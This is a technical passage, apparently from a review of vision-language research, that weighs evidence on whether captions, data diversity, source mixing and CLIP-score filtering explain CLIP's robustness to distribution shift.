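Even the weakest captioner in the table beats OpenAI's ordinary ImageNet ResNet-101 by 30 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R (67.7% against 37.7%), while leading it by only 2 points on ImageNet (78.3% against 76.2%). Neither its encoder nor its classifier was trained with a contrastive loss. On ImageNetV2, contrastive models and captioners are both close to the trend line, with the contrastive ViT-B/16 0.3 points above it and the captioner with attention probes 1.0 point above. This agrees with the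 earlier finding that fitting a classifier on ImageNet removes most of CLIP's advantage on ImageNetV2.

These probes don't measure the zero-shot robustness of captioners. Tschannen and colleagues also trained text encoders to match the frozen image encoders, and the larger captioner reached 77.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% for the contrastive model, but they didn't report the accuracy of these classifiers on shifted sets. They chose the probe settings by accuracy on held-out ImageNet images. Wortsman and colleagues found that settings with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy can differ by up to 8 points under shift, so a gap of a few points in the table may not come from the pretraining objective.

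The captioners also learned more from the language than the contrastive models did. In a test of choosing between a correct caption and one with some words swapped, the smaller CapPa model scored 83.1% and its contrastive counterpart 63.2%. If a better grasp of the text made image features more robust, the captioners should have been ahead on every shifted set, but the larger captioners were not ahead on all of them.

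## Studies in which captions do help

In the experiments described so far, captions mostly changed a model's accuracy, and seldom its robustness at a given accuracy. Other studies report that captions improve what a model learns from the same images, sometimes by a lot. These studies conflict with Fang and colleagues' work less than they seem to, because they mostly measured something other than effective robustness.

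### Captions against altered copies of the image

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP with SimCLR, which pairs each image with an altered copy of itself instead of a caption. To try to isolate this difference, they used both methods to train a ResNet-50 image encoder from random weights on the same images, with the same augmentation and carefully tuned settings. A few other differences remained. For example, CLIP needs a separate text encoder, and SimCLR compares each image with about twice as many mismatches.

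They then froze each encoder, fitted a linear probe on each of 12 other classification tasks, such as aircraft, flowers, food and pets, and averaged the results to get the model's transfer accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues also call this out-of-distribution performance, but it differs from accuracy on a set like ImageNet-Sketch, which keeps ImageNet's classes and changes the style of the pictures. In the transfer tasks, the probe learns new classes from labelled examples.

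Their cleanest test used COCO, a set of about 120,000 photographs with five captions each. Annotators had strict instructions to describe only the important parts, leave out proper names and use at least eight words. The figures are in per cent.

| Training on COCO | Accuracy on COCO | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels | 90.5 | 47.2 |
| SimCLR | 88.9 | 56.0 |
| SimCLR, paired with another image containing the same object | 89.3 | 58.7 |
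| CLIP, one caption per image | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, one of five captions chosen at random each time | 89.8 | 61.3 |

CLIP beat SimCLR by 1.5 points with one caption per image and by 5.3 points with five. SimCLR makes new copies of an image each time it trains on it, whereas ordinary CLIP reuses the same caption, so CLIP with five captions is the closer match. In the third row, SimCLR used object labels to choose which images to pair, and it beat CLIP with one caption. Part of what a caption supplies is therefore the information that two pictures show the same kind of thing.

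Matching the augmentation was essential, because a comparison using each method's usual augmentation would have mixed the effect of augmentation with that of the captions. With the light cropping that CLIP normally uses, CLIP's transfer accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.8% and SimCLR's from 56.0% to 5.2%.

### When a caption is worth having

COCO's captions are unusually good, so Santurkar and colleagues repeated the comparison on two web collections, Conceptual Captions and YFCC. Conceptual Captions is a heavily filtered set of 3.3 million web images with descriptive text from their pages. For YFCC, they used unfiltered Flickr titles this time. The table gives transfer accuracy in per cent.

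| Training images | Conceptual Captions, SimCLR | Conceptual Captions, CLIP | YFCC, SimCLR | YFCC, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 34.7 |
| 200,000 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 |
| 500,000 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| 2 million | 54.5 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 63.9 |

As the training set grew, SimCLR did not improve, while CLIP went from trailing SimCLR to leading it by about 9 to 11 points. Captions therefore helped only when there was enough data. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that captions can help more than any number of extra images, but results in their appendix weaken this claim. Two stronger image-only methods, BYOL and MoCLR, trained on 100 million images for 1,000 epochs, both average 66.1% on the 11 tasks listed there, compared with 63.3% for CLIP trained on 2 million YFCC pairs for 100 epochs. Image-only training can therefore catch up, but only with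 far more images and computation.

The captions also had to describe what is in the picture. People who post photographs tend to add what the viewer can't see, such as the date or the occasion. The researchers measured descriptiveness with BLIP, a model trained on images and text, which scored how well each caption matched its image. COCO scored highest and YFCC lowest. The researchers estimate that one COCO pair is as useful as two pairs from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. The transfer figures roughly agree with this estimate. CLIP reached 57.5% with 120,000 COCO pairs, 57.0% with 200,000 from Conceptual Captions and 58.8% with 500,000 from YFCC.

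These collections also contain different images, so the researchers kept 100,000 YFCC photographs and replaced their captions with ones that BLIP wrote. CLIP's transfer accuracy rose from 34.7% to 54.8%. This is their best evidence that the text matters, because the photographs stayed the same. But BLIP's captions bring in knowledge from BLIP's own training data, and with one caption per image CLIP was still slightly behind SimCLR's 55.5%. CLIP passed SimCLR with two captions per image (56.9%) and reached 58.8% with five.

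The last condition was low variability, meaning that captions describe similar things in similar ways. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by generating COCO captions from the object labels, such as "A photo of a person, a tennis racket, a sports ball, a car." With every object listed under a fixed name, transfer accuracy was 59.2%. Listing only a random subset of the objects lowered it to 57.7%, and also varying the wording lowered it to 56.6%. A single human caption per image gave 57.5%, less than the complete list of objects. But five human captions per image gave 61.3%, against at most 59.3% for five generated ones, so people's sentences contain useful information beyond the object names.

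Zhao and colleagues found that longer captions written by a language model sharply lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. This probably differs from the linear-probe results because zero-shot classification compares images with short prompts, which are unlike long captions, whereas a linear probe learns its class weights from labelled images.

### JANuS and a classifier trained on labels

Feuer and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, which is closer to the question about CLIP. They wanted a data set on which both label and caption models could become accurate. In 2022 they released CaptionNet, which largely the same team presented again as JANuS (Joint Annotations and Names Set) in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*. Every image has a caption and a label for one of 100 ImageNet classes. There are four parts:

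- ImageNet-100 is the enlarged 100-class version of ImageNet-Captions, including more than 50,000 images that the researchers found on Flickr and checked by hand.
- OpenImages-100 has 135,000 images with human labels, from a public collection that did not select pictures to fit ImageNet's classes.
- LAION-100 has 454,000 web images, selected by searching their captions for class names.
- YFCC-100 has 375,000 Flickr images, selected in the same way.

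Search terms can be unreliable labels. The researchers checked 500 results for "daisy flower" by hand and found all of them usable, but only 135 of the 500 they checked for "feather boa" were.

The table gives the 2023 study's results, in per cent, for ResNet-50 models trained with labels and cross-entropy. The shifted average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, restricted to the same classes.

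| Training images | Approximate number | ImageNet, 100 classes | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0.12 million | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet-100 and OpenImages-100 | 0.26 million | 90.4 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-100 and LAION-100 | 0.58 million | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| All of JANuS | 1.1 million | 90.8 | 65.6 |
| JANuS and more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| Standard ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |

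Three of these models have ordinary accuracy between 90.1% and 90.8%, yet their accuracy under shift ranges from 51.2% to 65.6%. The JANuS model also beats the model trained on standard ImageNet by 15 points under shift, although it was trained on about as many images and has lower ordinary accuracy. None of these models had a text encoder, so the result supports Fang and colleagues' view that varied images can make a model robust without language supervision.

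The largest label model nearly matched CLIP under shift. Feuer and colleagues had measured OpenAI's CLIP model on the same 100 classes at 90.0% on ImageNet and 70.7% under shift. The label model scored 92.7% and 70.2%. It did better on ImageNetV2 (87.7% against 86.7%) and ImageNet-R (78.0% against 76.4%), and worse on ImageNet-Sketch (70.0% against 71.3%) and ImageNet-A (44.9% against 48.2%). CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is lower, so at equal ImageNet accuracy it would keep a small lead under shift.

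However, a CLIP ViT-L/14 had labelled some of the 2.4 million images, so OpenAI's captions still influenced the classifier indirectly. In the 2022 study, CLIP's labels for ImageNet-100 were 90% correct, hardly better than those from a caption search, but the model trained on them was 6.4 points more accurate than the one trained on the caption-search labels. CLIP's mistakes may be more helpful than random ones. The 1.1 million-image model in the table doesn't depend on CLIP's labels, because a different image model, a Swin Transformer, supplied the missing ones. With labels from a caption search instead, it scored 87.1% on ImageNet and 59.4% under shift, still well above the model trained on standard ImageNet.

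The comparison also favours the label model because the researchers chose its images for these 100 classes, while OpenAI's 400 million pairs cover the wide range of things people post on the web. JANuS therefore shows that a classifier for a narrow task can be robust without captions, but not that labels could replace captions for a general model. JANuS also lacks a caption model of similar accuracy, since the one trained on 1.1 million images with machine-written captions reached only 67.0% on ImageNet.

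### Captions and labels at equal accuracy

In their 2022 study, Feuer and colleagues made a closer comparison on ordinary web data by training one model on captions and another on labels extracted from the same captions. The caption models usually did better under shift, but they were usually also more accurate on ImageNet. The table corrects for this difference by moving each label model along a trend line until it matches the caption model's ImageNet accuracy. The adjusted figures are approximate because they use the slope of 0.76 on the logit scale that Crabbé and colleagues found for ordinary ImageNet models. Figures are in per cent except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

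| Images | Captions: ImageNet | Captions: shifted | Labels: ImageNet | Labels: shifted | Labels: shifted, adjusted | Caption lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC, 2.3 million, standard class names | 14.3 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| YFCC, 3.9 million, standard class names | 23.8 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| YFCC, 2.2 million, researchers' own names | 16.5 | 7.6 | 14.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
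| YFCC, 3.1 million, researchers' own names | 20.2 | 9.8 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| LAION, 2.6 million | 33.2 | 24.2 | 31.3 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 1.5 |
| CC-12M, 2.4 million | 18.9 | 15.8 | 21.1 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 0.2 |

(Another table in the paper gives higher shifted averages for the run with 2.2 million images, 10.8% and 8.4%. The figures here agree with the paper's scores for the four separate test sets.)

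The caption model leads in all six pairs, but by no more than 1.5 points in five of them. On YFCC, the lead was larger when the researchers searched for the standard class names than when they used their own list. That difference suggests a problem with the labels, or with which images the search selected, more than a benefit of language. A lead this small can't explain why OpenAI's best CLIP model beat a ResNet-101 by 35 points on sketches.

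The apparent lead of label models on LAION comes from a comparison in which the two models were trained on different selections of images. A label model trained on 8 million images whose captions named exactly one class scored 34.2% on ImageNet and 28.6% under shift. A caption model trained on 13.7 million LAION images without this filter scored 35.1% and 25.7%. The label model's lead under shift came entirely from renditions and sketches.

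Even when accuracy is held fixed, captions have the advantage of letting a model learn from images whose captions name none of the test classes. Feuer and colleagues trained a caption model on 10 million YFCC images whose captions matched no ImageNet class name, and it still reached 12.7% on ImageNet. A label model would have had no images to train on. When they added 3.9 million YFCC images to ImageNet-100, most of them from classes outside the 100, the caption model's accuracy rose by 12 points and its average accuracy on the shifted test sets rose by 11. The label model's accuracy fell by 25 points and its shifted average by 15. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' argument that language helps indirectly, by making more images usable.

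### Robustness to imbalance

Wen and colleagues also found that fuller captions make CLIP more robust, though they used "robust" to mean less biased towards classes with many training images. They compared accuracy across classes and checked whether a model predicted common classes more often than rare ones. On ImageNet-Captions, adding more of the Flickr text to each caption lowered the bias and raised accuracy on ImageNet.

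The study also used LAIONet, a set of LAION images whose captions match ImageNet classes. A filter based on CLIP's text encoder controls how similar the images within a class are. With the number of images fixed at 450,000, a looser filter gave more varied images and less biased models, while severe imbalance made the models more biased. In this experiment, "distribution shift" means the difference between the web images used for training and the ImageNet images used for testing. The models were not tested on sketches, renditions or unusual viewpoints.

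Another of their measures concerns the image features themselves:

NC1 = Tr( Σ_W Σ_B† ) / C

Here Σ_W is the covariance of image features around their class averages, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. † marks the pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse), Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and C is the number of classes. NC1 is near zero when a model gives all images of a class nearly the same features. CLIP models trained against OpenAI's frozen text encoder kept more within-class variation than models trained on labels, even when the label-trained models used the same text encoder's embeddings as class weights.

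Xue and colleagues' theory links robustness to features that vary within a class, so this could matter under distribution shift. But the model that Fang and colleagues trained against a frozen OpenAI text encoder gained no effective robustness.

CLIP's resistance to class imbalance may raise its accuracy under distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* reports that on OpenImages-100, which has very uneven classes, a CLIP model trained on class-name templates reached 69.4% on ImageNet and 39.9% under shift, against 66.7% and 36.7% for a label model. After the researchers corrected the imbalance, the label model reached 81.2% and 42.3%. A team that compared the two models only on the uneven data could mistake a benefit of CLIP's training task for a benefit of language.

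### How the findings fit together

| Study | Images | Text | Outcome measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ImageNet-Captions, YFCC-15M | Flickr text | Effective robustness | Captions add little or nothing |
| Santurkar and colleagues | COCO, Conceptual Captions, YFCC | Human, web and machine-written captions | Transfer accuracy | Captions beat SimCLR with enough data and good text |
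| Feuer and colleagues | YFCC, LAION, CC-12M | Web captions, or labels extracted from them | Raw shifted accuracy | Captions lead by 0.2 to 3.0 points at equal accuracy |
| *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* | JANuS | Mainly labels | Raw shifted accuracy | A label model nearly matches CLIP on 100 classes |
| Wen and colleagues | ImageNet-Captions, LAIONet | Templates and Flickr text | Bias towards common classes | Fuller text reduces bias |

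Comparing models with the same ordinary accuracy removes most of the disagreement about accuracy under distribution shift, but CLIP's advantage in transfer remains. On COCO, CLIP trained with five captions per image and SimCLR differ by less than a point in ordinary accuracy, yet CLIP leads by 5.3 points in transfer. This result compares captions with no supervision, whereas Fang and colleagues compared captions with labels. In 2025, Liu and colleagues returned to the comparison with image-only training, using DINO, a newer method than SimCLR.

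It is less clear whether descriptive captions would improve robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet. Feuer and colleagues tested this on a small scale by replacing Flickr text with captions based on BLIP's output, keeping the images the same. On ImageNet-100, ordinary and shifted accuracy changed by at most about 0.1 points. On OpenImages-100, ordinary accuracy rose from 19.7% to 28.3% and shifted accuracy from 9.5% to 13.1%. The same slope of 0.76 predicts this rise in shifted accuracy, so the better captions made the model more accurate but added no effective robustness. However, both sets have fewer than 140,000 images, and in Santurkar and colleagues' experiments the advantage of captions was still growing at 2 million images.

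## Six web sources and what happens when they are mixed

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing ImageNet with one web collection at a time, which doesn't show which web images help or whether adding other kinds would help more. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training CLIP models on six web collections, separately and in combination.

### The six collections

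| Collection | Origin of the images and text | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr photographs with titles or descriptions | 14.8 million |
| LAION | Web pages archived by Common Crawl, 2014 to 2021 | 15.5 million |
| CC-12M | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums, 2008 to 2020 | 11.9 million |
| Shutterstock | A stock-image website, crawled in 2021 | 15.5 million |
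| WIT | Wikipedia pages, English descriptions only | 5.0 million |

LAION and CC-12M use alt text, the words a web page supplies for readers who can't see an image. RedCaps draws on forums that post mostly photographs, but not of people. The WIT dataset discussed here is different from OpenAI's own 400 million pairs, which Radford and colleagues also call WIT.

Nguyen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the image encoder and normally trained for 16 epochs. They varied the number of pairs and the length of training to get models of different accuracy, which they needed to draw a trend line for each collection. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

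On ImageNetV2, models trained on the six collections all fell on the same line, but they differed on the other test sets. Shutterstock models did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps models had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. The carefully curated Wikipedia pairs did not generally produce more robust models than minimally filtered pairs.

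Shutterstock may well lead on sketches because its images include illustrations. A random sample of its pairs contains hand-drawn plants, icons and other vector art. RedCaps may do well on ObjectNet because Reddit users photograph their own belongings in ordinary rooms. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

Models trained on the six sources fall on the same line on ImageNetV2, so results on that test set don't distinguish the sources. This is another reason to be cautious about the loss-function comparisons on DataComp, where ImageNetV2 was the only test of distribution shift.

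Radford and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they trained one model on YFCC and another on an equally large sample of OpenAI's data. The two did about equally well on average across all the tests, but differed by more than 10 points on some specialised tasks. The YFCC model was better at birds and flowers, and the other was better at cars and pets. Radford and colleagues suspected that these differences reflected how many relevant pictures each collection held. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) broke robustness down by visual factors such as shape and pattern. CLIP models trained on different collections again formed distinct trends, and no collection was best on every factor.

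### Mixing the training data

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether training on several collections combines their strengths. They first mixed YFCC and LAION, taking 7.5 million pairs from each to match the 15 million used in the single-source runs. The mixture's trend line fell between the YFCC line and the LAION line.

Training on all the data from both collections, about 30 million pairs, did not move the line. These models had every pair available to the models trained on LAION alone and 15 million more, yet they were less robust on ImageNet-R. Varying the proportions of YFCC and LAION within a fixed total of 15 million pairs moved the line smoothly between the line for YFCC alone and the line for LAION alone.

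Mixing YFCC with RedCaps gave the same result. So did mixing all six collections, with 2.7 million pairs from each. On every shifted set, that mixture was less robust than the best single source for that set. The effect doesn't depend on captions. Nguyen and colleagues also trained ordinary ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a similar set that adds shrunken ImageNet pictures. With the total fixed at 50,000 images, the classifiers trained on a mixture again fell between the two single-source lines.

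Nguyen and colleagues describe mixing as diluting the robustness of the best source. That is accurate for each test set separately, but no source was best on all of them. A model trained only on Shutterstock does well on sketches but does worse on ObjectNet than one trained on RedCaps. A mixture, with its intermediate robustness, could be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which shift to expect. Nguyen and colleagues advise testing each source separately and then taking more data from the better ones, which requires first deciding which shifts matter.

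Pooling sources can still raise a model's accuracy, moving it up its line, even if dilution makes the line itself slightly worse. *DataComp* (2023), the study that introduced the DataComp collection, combined its filtered web data with CC-12M, YFCC, RedCaps and Shutterstock, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points in its large-scale setting.

### Combining the models' answers

Sources can also be combined after training. Output mixing, as Nguyen and colleagues call it, trains a separate CLIP model on each source and averages the models' class scores to produce one prediction.

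Averaging the scores of a YFCC model and a LAION model from the same epoch, with equal weight on each, gave a result on the line of a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two collections. The same was true of six models trained on 2.7 million pairs each. It was also true when one of the averaged models had itself been trained on a mixture. Averaging the scores of a model trained on 5 million YFCC and 5 million LAION pairs with those of a model trained on 5 million CC-12M pairs gave results on the line of a model trained on all 15 million.

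This reduces the compute needed to predict the effect of adding a new source. A team that already has a model trained on its existing data can train a second one on the new source alone, then average the two models' scores to estimate where a combined model's line would fall.

Averaging models can still improve accuracy. *MobileCLIP* (2023) joined the embeddings of two ViT-L/14 models, one trained on DataComp and the other trained by OpenAI. The DataComp model's average accuracy was 66.3%, the OpenAI model's was 61.7%, and the combined model's was 67.3%. WiSE-FT, which averages weights instead of scores, also had higher accuracy, with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 between that of the two models it averaged.

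### Why sample size cancels

Recht and colleagues explained the trend line in terms of image difficulty and classifier skill. Their explanation puts every classifier on the same line, so it can't explain why different training data give different lines. Nguyen and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the line does depend on the training data.

There are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and an image is a list of d numbers. Images of one class scatter around a point θ and images of the other around −θ, so

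x = yθ + noise

where the noise in each coordinate is independent, with standard deviation ‖θ‖/ρ. Here ‖θ‖ is the length of θ and ρ measures how strong the signal is relative to the noise. (It has nothing to do with the ρ that stood for effective robustness earlier.) The training data have their own θ and ρ. The reference test, which plays the part of ImageNet, has θ₁ and ρ₁, and the shifted test has θ₂ and ρ₂.

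The classifier θ̂ is the average of the training images, each multiplied by its label y. Since y² = 1, each product is θ plus noise. Averaging n products keeps θ and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. To classify a new image, the model takes the dot product of the image with θ̂ and predicts +1 if it is positive. A factor ξ scales the remaining noise to allow for training methods that are better or worse than plain averaging.

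On the reference test, the prediction is correct when the dot product of yx and θ̂ is positive. Its average value is ‖θ₁‖‖θ‖cos(θ₁,θ), where the cosine measures how closely the training direction agrees with the test direction. The noise in the test image also multiplies the leftover noise in the classifier, and these products add up over d coordinates to a standard deviation of ‖θ₁‖‖θ‖ξ√d / (ρ₁ρ√n). A sum of many small independent terms is close to normally distributed, so the chance of a positive result is Φ of the average divided by the standard deviation:

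acc₁ = Φ( cos(θ₁,θ) · ρ₁ · (ρ/ξ) · √(n/d) )

The shifted test has the same formula with θ₂ and ρ₂. The probit undoes Φ, so dividing one transformed accuracy by the other gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) / Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = cos(θ₂,θ)ρ₂ / ( cos(θ₁,θ)ρ₁ )

This ratio is the slope of the trend line. The number of training images n, the training method ξ and the training noise ρ appear in both accuracies and cancel. What remains is the difficulty of the two tests and how well the training data agree with each. This is Theorem 1. (The accuracy formula leaves out the test image's noise along θ itself, which matters once training data are plentiful. Including it multiplies both transformed accuracies by the same factor, so the slope doesn't change.)

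Suppose the two tests are equally noisy and the training data have a cosine of 0.8 with the reference test and 0.4 with the shifted one. The line then has a slope of 0.5. A model with transformed accuracies of 0.4 and 0.2 is right 65.5% of the time on the reference test and 57.9% on the shifted test. Training on four times as many images doubles both transformed accuracies, to 0.8 and 0.4, which raises the accuracies to 78.8% and 65.5% and keeps the model on the same line.

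### Why a mixture falls between its sources

Averaging training images from two sources gives a direction between the directions of the separate sources. By Theorem 2, the slope of the mixture is then always between their two slopes.

Source A is the one above, with cosines of 0.8 with the reference test and 0.4 with the shifted test. Source B has cosines of 0.6 and 0.54, so its slope is 0.9. Both directions have length one and all the noise is equal. In an equal mixture, the cosines average (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 for the reference test and (0.4 + 0.54)/2 = 0.47 for the shifted test, so the mixture's slope is 0.47/0.7, or about 0.67. The averaged direction is shorter than either original, but its length cancels in the ratio.

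The table shows accuracies in per cent. It assumes that training on A alone gives transformed accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4, and that B alone and the equal mixture each have as many images as A alone. The last row pools all the images from A and B, which doubles the number of images and multiplies the equal mixture's transformed accuracies by √2.

| Training data | Reference test | Shifted test | Slope |
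|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 78.8 | 65.5 | 0.50 |
| B only | 72.6 | 70.5 | 0.90 |
| Half A, half B | 75.8 | 68.1 | 0.67 |
| All of A and all of B | 83.9 | 74.7 | 0.67 |

The pooled model is the most accurate on both tests, but its slope is lower than B's. Pooling can therefore raise accuracy, as it did for *DataComp*, and still dilute robustness.

The mixture's slope is a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.9, with weights that depend on how well each source agrees with the reference test. A agrees better, so the equal mixture's slope is slightly nearer to A's. With three images from B for every one from A, the slope rises to 2.02/2.6, or about 0.78. No proportion can raise it above 0.9. This matches the smooth change between YFCC and LAION.

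The formula also shows a weakness of slope as a measure of robustness. A source can have a high slope because it agrees well with the shifted test or because it agrees badly with the reference test. A third source with cosines of 0.3 and 0.27 would have the same slope as B, 0.9, but its accuracies in the table would be only 61.8% and 60.6%.

Shi and colleagues found something similar in practice. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet and on mixtures of both, then tested them on CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected version of CIFAR-10. The table shows average effective robustness in points, measured first against the accuracy predicted from CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, then against the accuracy predicted from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracy.

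| Trained on | CIFAR-10 as reference | Both as references |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.65 | −0.76 |
| Mixture | −0.64 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | 3.91 | 0.56 |

With one reference, the ImageNet models look much more robust and the mixture falls between the two groups. With two references, the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.3. Nguyen and colleagues used only ImageNet as their reference, so some of the spread among their six lines may reflect how much each collection differs from ImageNet. That probably doesn't explain all of the spread, because the order of the sources changes from one shifted test to another, and a single distance from ImageNet would not produce that.

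### Filtering with a model that is already robust

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, wanted a public collection as large as the private one OpenAI used to train CLIP. The alt text of most web images is missing, useless or about something else, so they had to filter heavily. They took every image with alt text from Common Crawl's archive and dropped duplicates and pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. Then they ran an OpenAI CLIP model on each remaining pair and discarded those whose image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained.

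CLIP-score filtering has since become common, and the threshold varies. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) lists 0.28 for the English part of LAION's later, larger collection. One DataComp filter keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs, a cutoff of 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every model. In the boxer example, the photograph's similarity to its correct text was 0.28, so the LAION-400M filter would have discarded that pair.

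Early CLIP models trained on LAION did about as well as OpenAI's, which was not obvious in advance. Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible reason in Theorem 3. In their two-class setting, suppose an existing model has a better slope than a model trained on the raw data would have. The filter keeps each training example with a probability that rises with its agreement with the existing model. Because the noise is the same in every direction, filtering doesn't change the average of the data in directions unrelated to the existing model. Along the model's own direction, the average increases. The filtered data therefore have the direction

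θ_raw + c · θ_existing

with c greater than zero. That is a mixture of two directions, so Theorem 2 applies, and the slope ends up between the raw data's slope and the existing model's. If the raw data are like source A, the filter is like source B, and c is 0.5, the slope is (0.4 + 0.27)/(0.8 + 0.3), or 0.61, compared with 0.5 without the filter.

The theorem also implies that, in this setting, a model trained on the filtered data can be no more robust than the model used to filter it, however strict the filter. The theorem depends on the assumption that OpenAI's CLIP has a better slope than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl pairs, which Nguyen and colleagues had not checked. They suggest comparing LAION with an unfiltered sample from the same archive. Later groups have applied such filters to billions of pairs.

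If the theorem describes real filtering even roughly, LAION's robustness comes partly from OpenAI's private data, so LAION is a less independent source than its web origin suggests. YFCC-15M doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI selected it with hand-written rules. Both filters kept between a seventh and an eighth of their original collections.

### What "diverse" can mean

Fang and colleagues credit CLIP's robustness to a diverse training distribution. Yet training on a mixture of six websites produced a less robust model than training on the best one alone. These findings need not conflict, because "diverse" can describe either the kinds of picture in a training set or the number of places they come from.

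Web collections differ from ImageNet in the range of pictures they cover. A collection that includes drawings, odd angles and cluttered rooms lets a model learn from them before it is tested on them. OpenAI built its dataset to have this breadth. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the company kept at most about 20,000 image-text pairs for each of its 500,000 search terms. The 400 million pairs average 800 per term, so the cap mainly limited the most common subjects.

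Adding a source increases coverage only if it contains pictures that were missing. LAION already contains many drawings and paintings. Adding Flickr photographs lowers the share of drawings and paintings, which is a likely reason for the lower robustness on ImageNet-R.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, varied the coverage of the training data while keeping its source fixed. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions in LAION, which gave them 57 million clear photographs and 16 million clear renditions. They trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 image encoder on sets of 57 million pairs. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, over five test sets of photographs (including ImageNet) and seven of renditions.

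| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions nearly doubled accuracy on renditions without lowering accuracy on photographs. Every picture in the first three rows came from the same web crawl, so the number of sources did not change. The random sample did about as well with fewer clear renditions, an estimated 8% to 14% of the set, though it also contained many images that the classifier couldn't place in either group. These results don't settle whether a model still counts as robust when its training set contains the kind of picture it is tested on. That question led other researchers to remove training images that resemble the test images.

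These results also show where Theorem 2 is too simple. A linear classifier has only one direction, so training on two sources forces a compromise between them. A neural network can learn some features for photographs and others for drawings, and here it improved on one without getting worse on the other. The trend lines of mixtures still fall between those of their parts, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found, but mixing can do very little harm when one part is already plentiful.

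Variety unrelated to the test seems to matter much less. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pretrained ordinary classifiers on labelled images, fine-tuned them to recognise animals in camera-trap photographs, and tested them on photographs from new cameras. With the total fixed at 60,000 pretraining images, using four times as many classes or four times as many images per class made no difference to effective robustness. Adding subclasses to each class had no effect either. Models pretrained only on ImageNet's object classes were as robust as models pretrained only on its animals.

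The number of pretraining images mattered most. Pretraining already helped noticeably with 25,000 images but hardly at all with 5,000. This seems to conflict with the finding that training set size does not change effective robustness, but that finding applies when all the training images come from one distribution. These models trained on two distributions in turn, so the number of pretraining images affects how much of the first distribution's influence remains after fine-tuning.

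One result favours using many sources. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four released CLIP ViT-L/14 models on several kinds of attacks and difficult images, and the model trained on data from several sources did best in every category. But the four training sets also differed in size and filtering, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources. On ImageNet-R, the four models' failure rates differed by only about 3 percentage points.

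### Whether 15 million pairs are enough

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, 27 to 80 times as many as Nguyen and colleagues used in their single-source runs. Repeating the experiments with all six sources and their mixtures at that scale was not feasible, since one of OpenAI's ResNet models alone took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors.

They give three reasons to expect their findings to hold with larger training sets. First, Radford and colleagues' models, which ranged widely in size, formed a consistent trend under distribution shift. Second, OpenCLIP's developers, who made an open reproduction of CLIP's training code, reported that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer share the effective robustness trend of OpenAI's models. Third, Miller and colleagues found that training on subsets as small as 1% of the data left the trend line unchanged, and five million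 pairs are about 1% of OpenAI's total. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' larger runs add some support, since the disadvantage of training only on photographs was about the same for every training set from 4 million to 57 million pairs.

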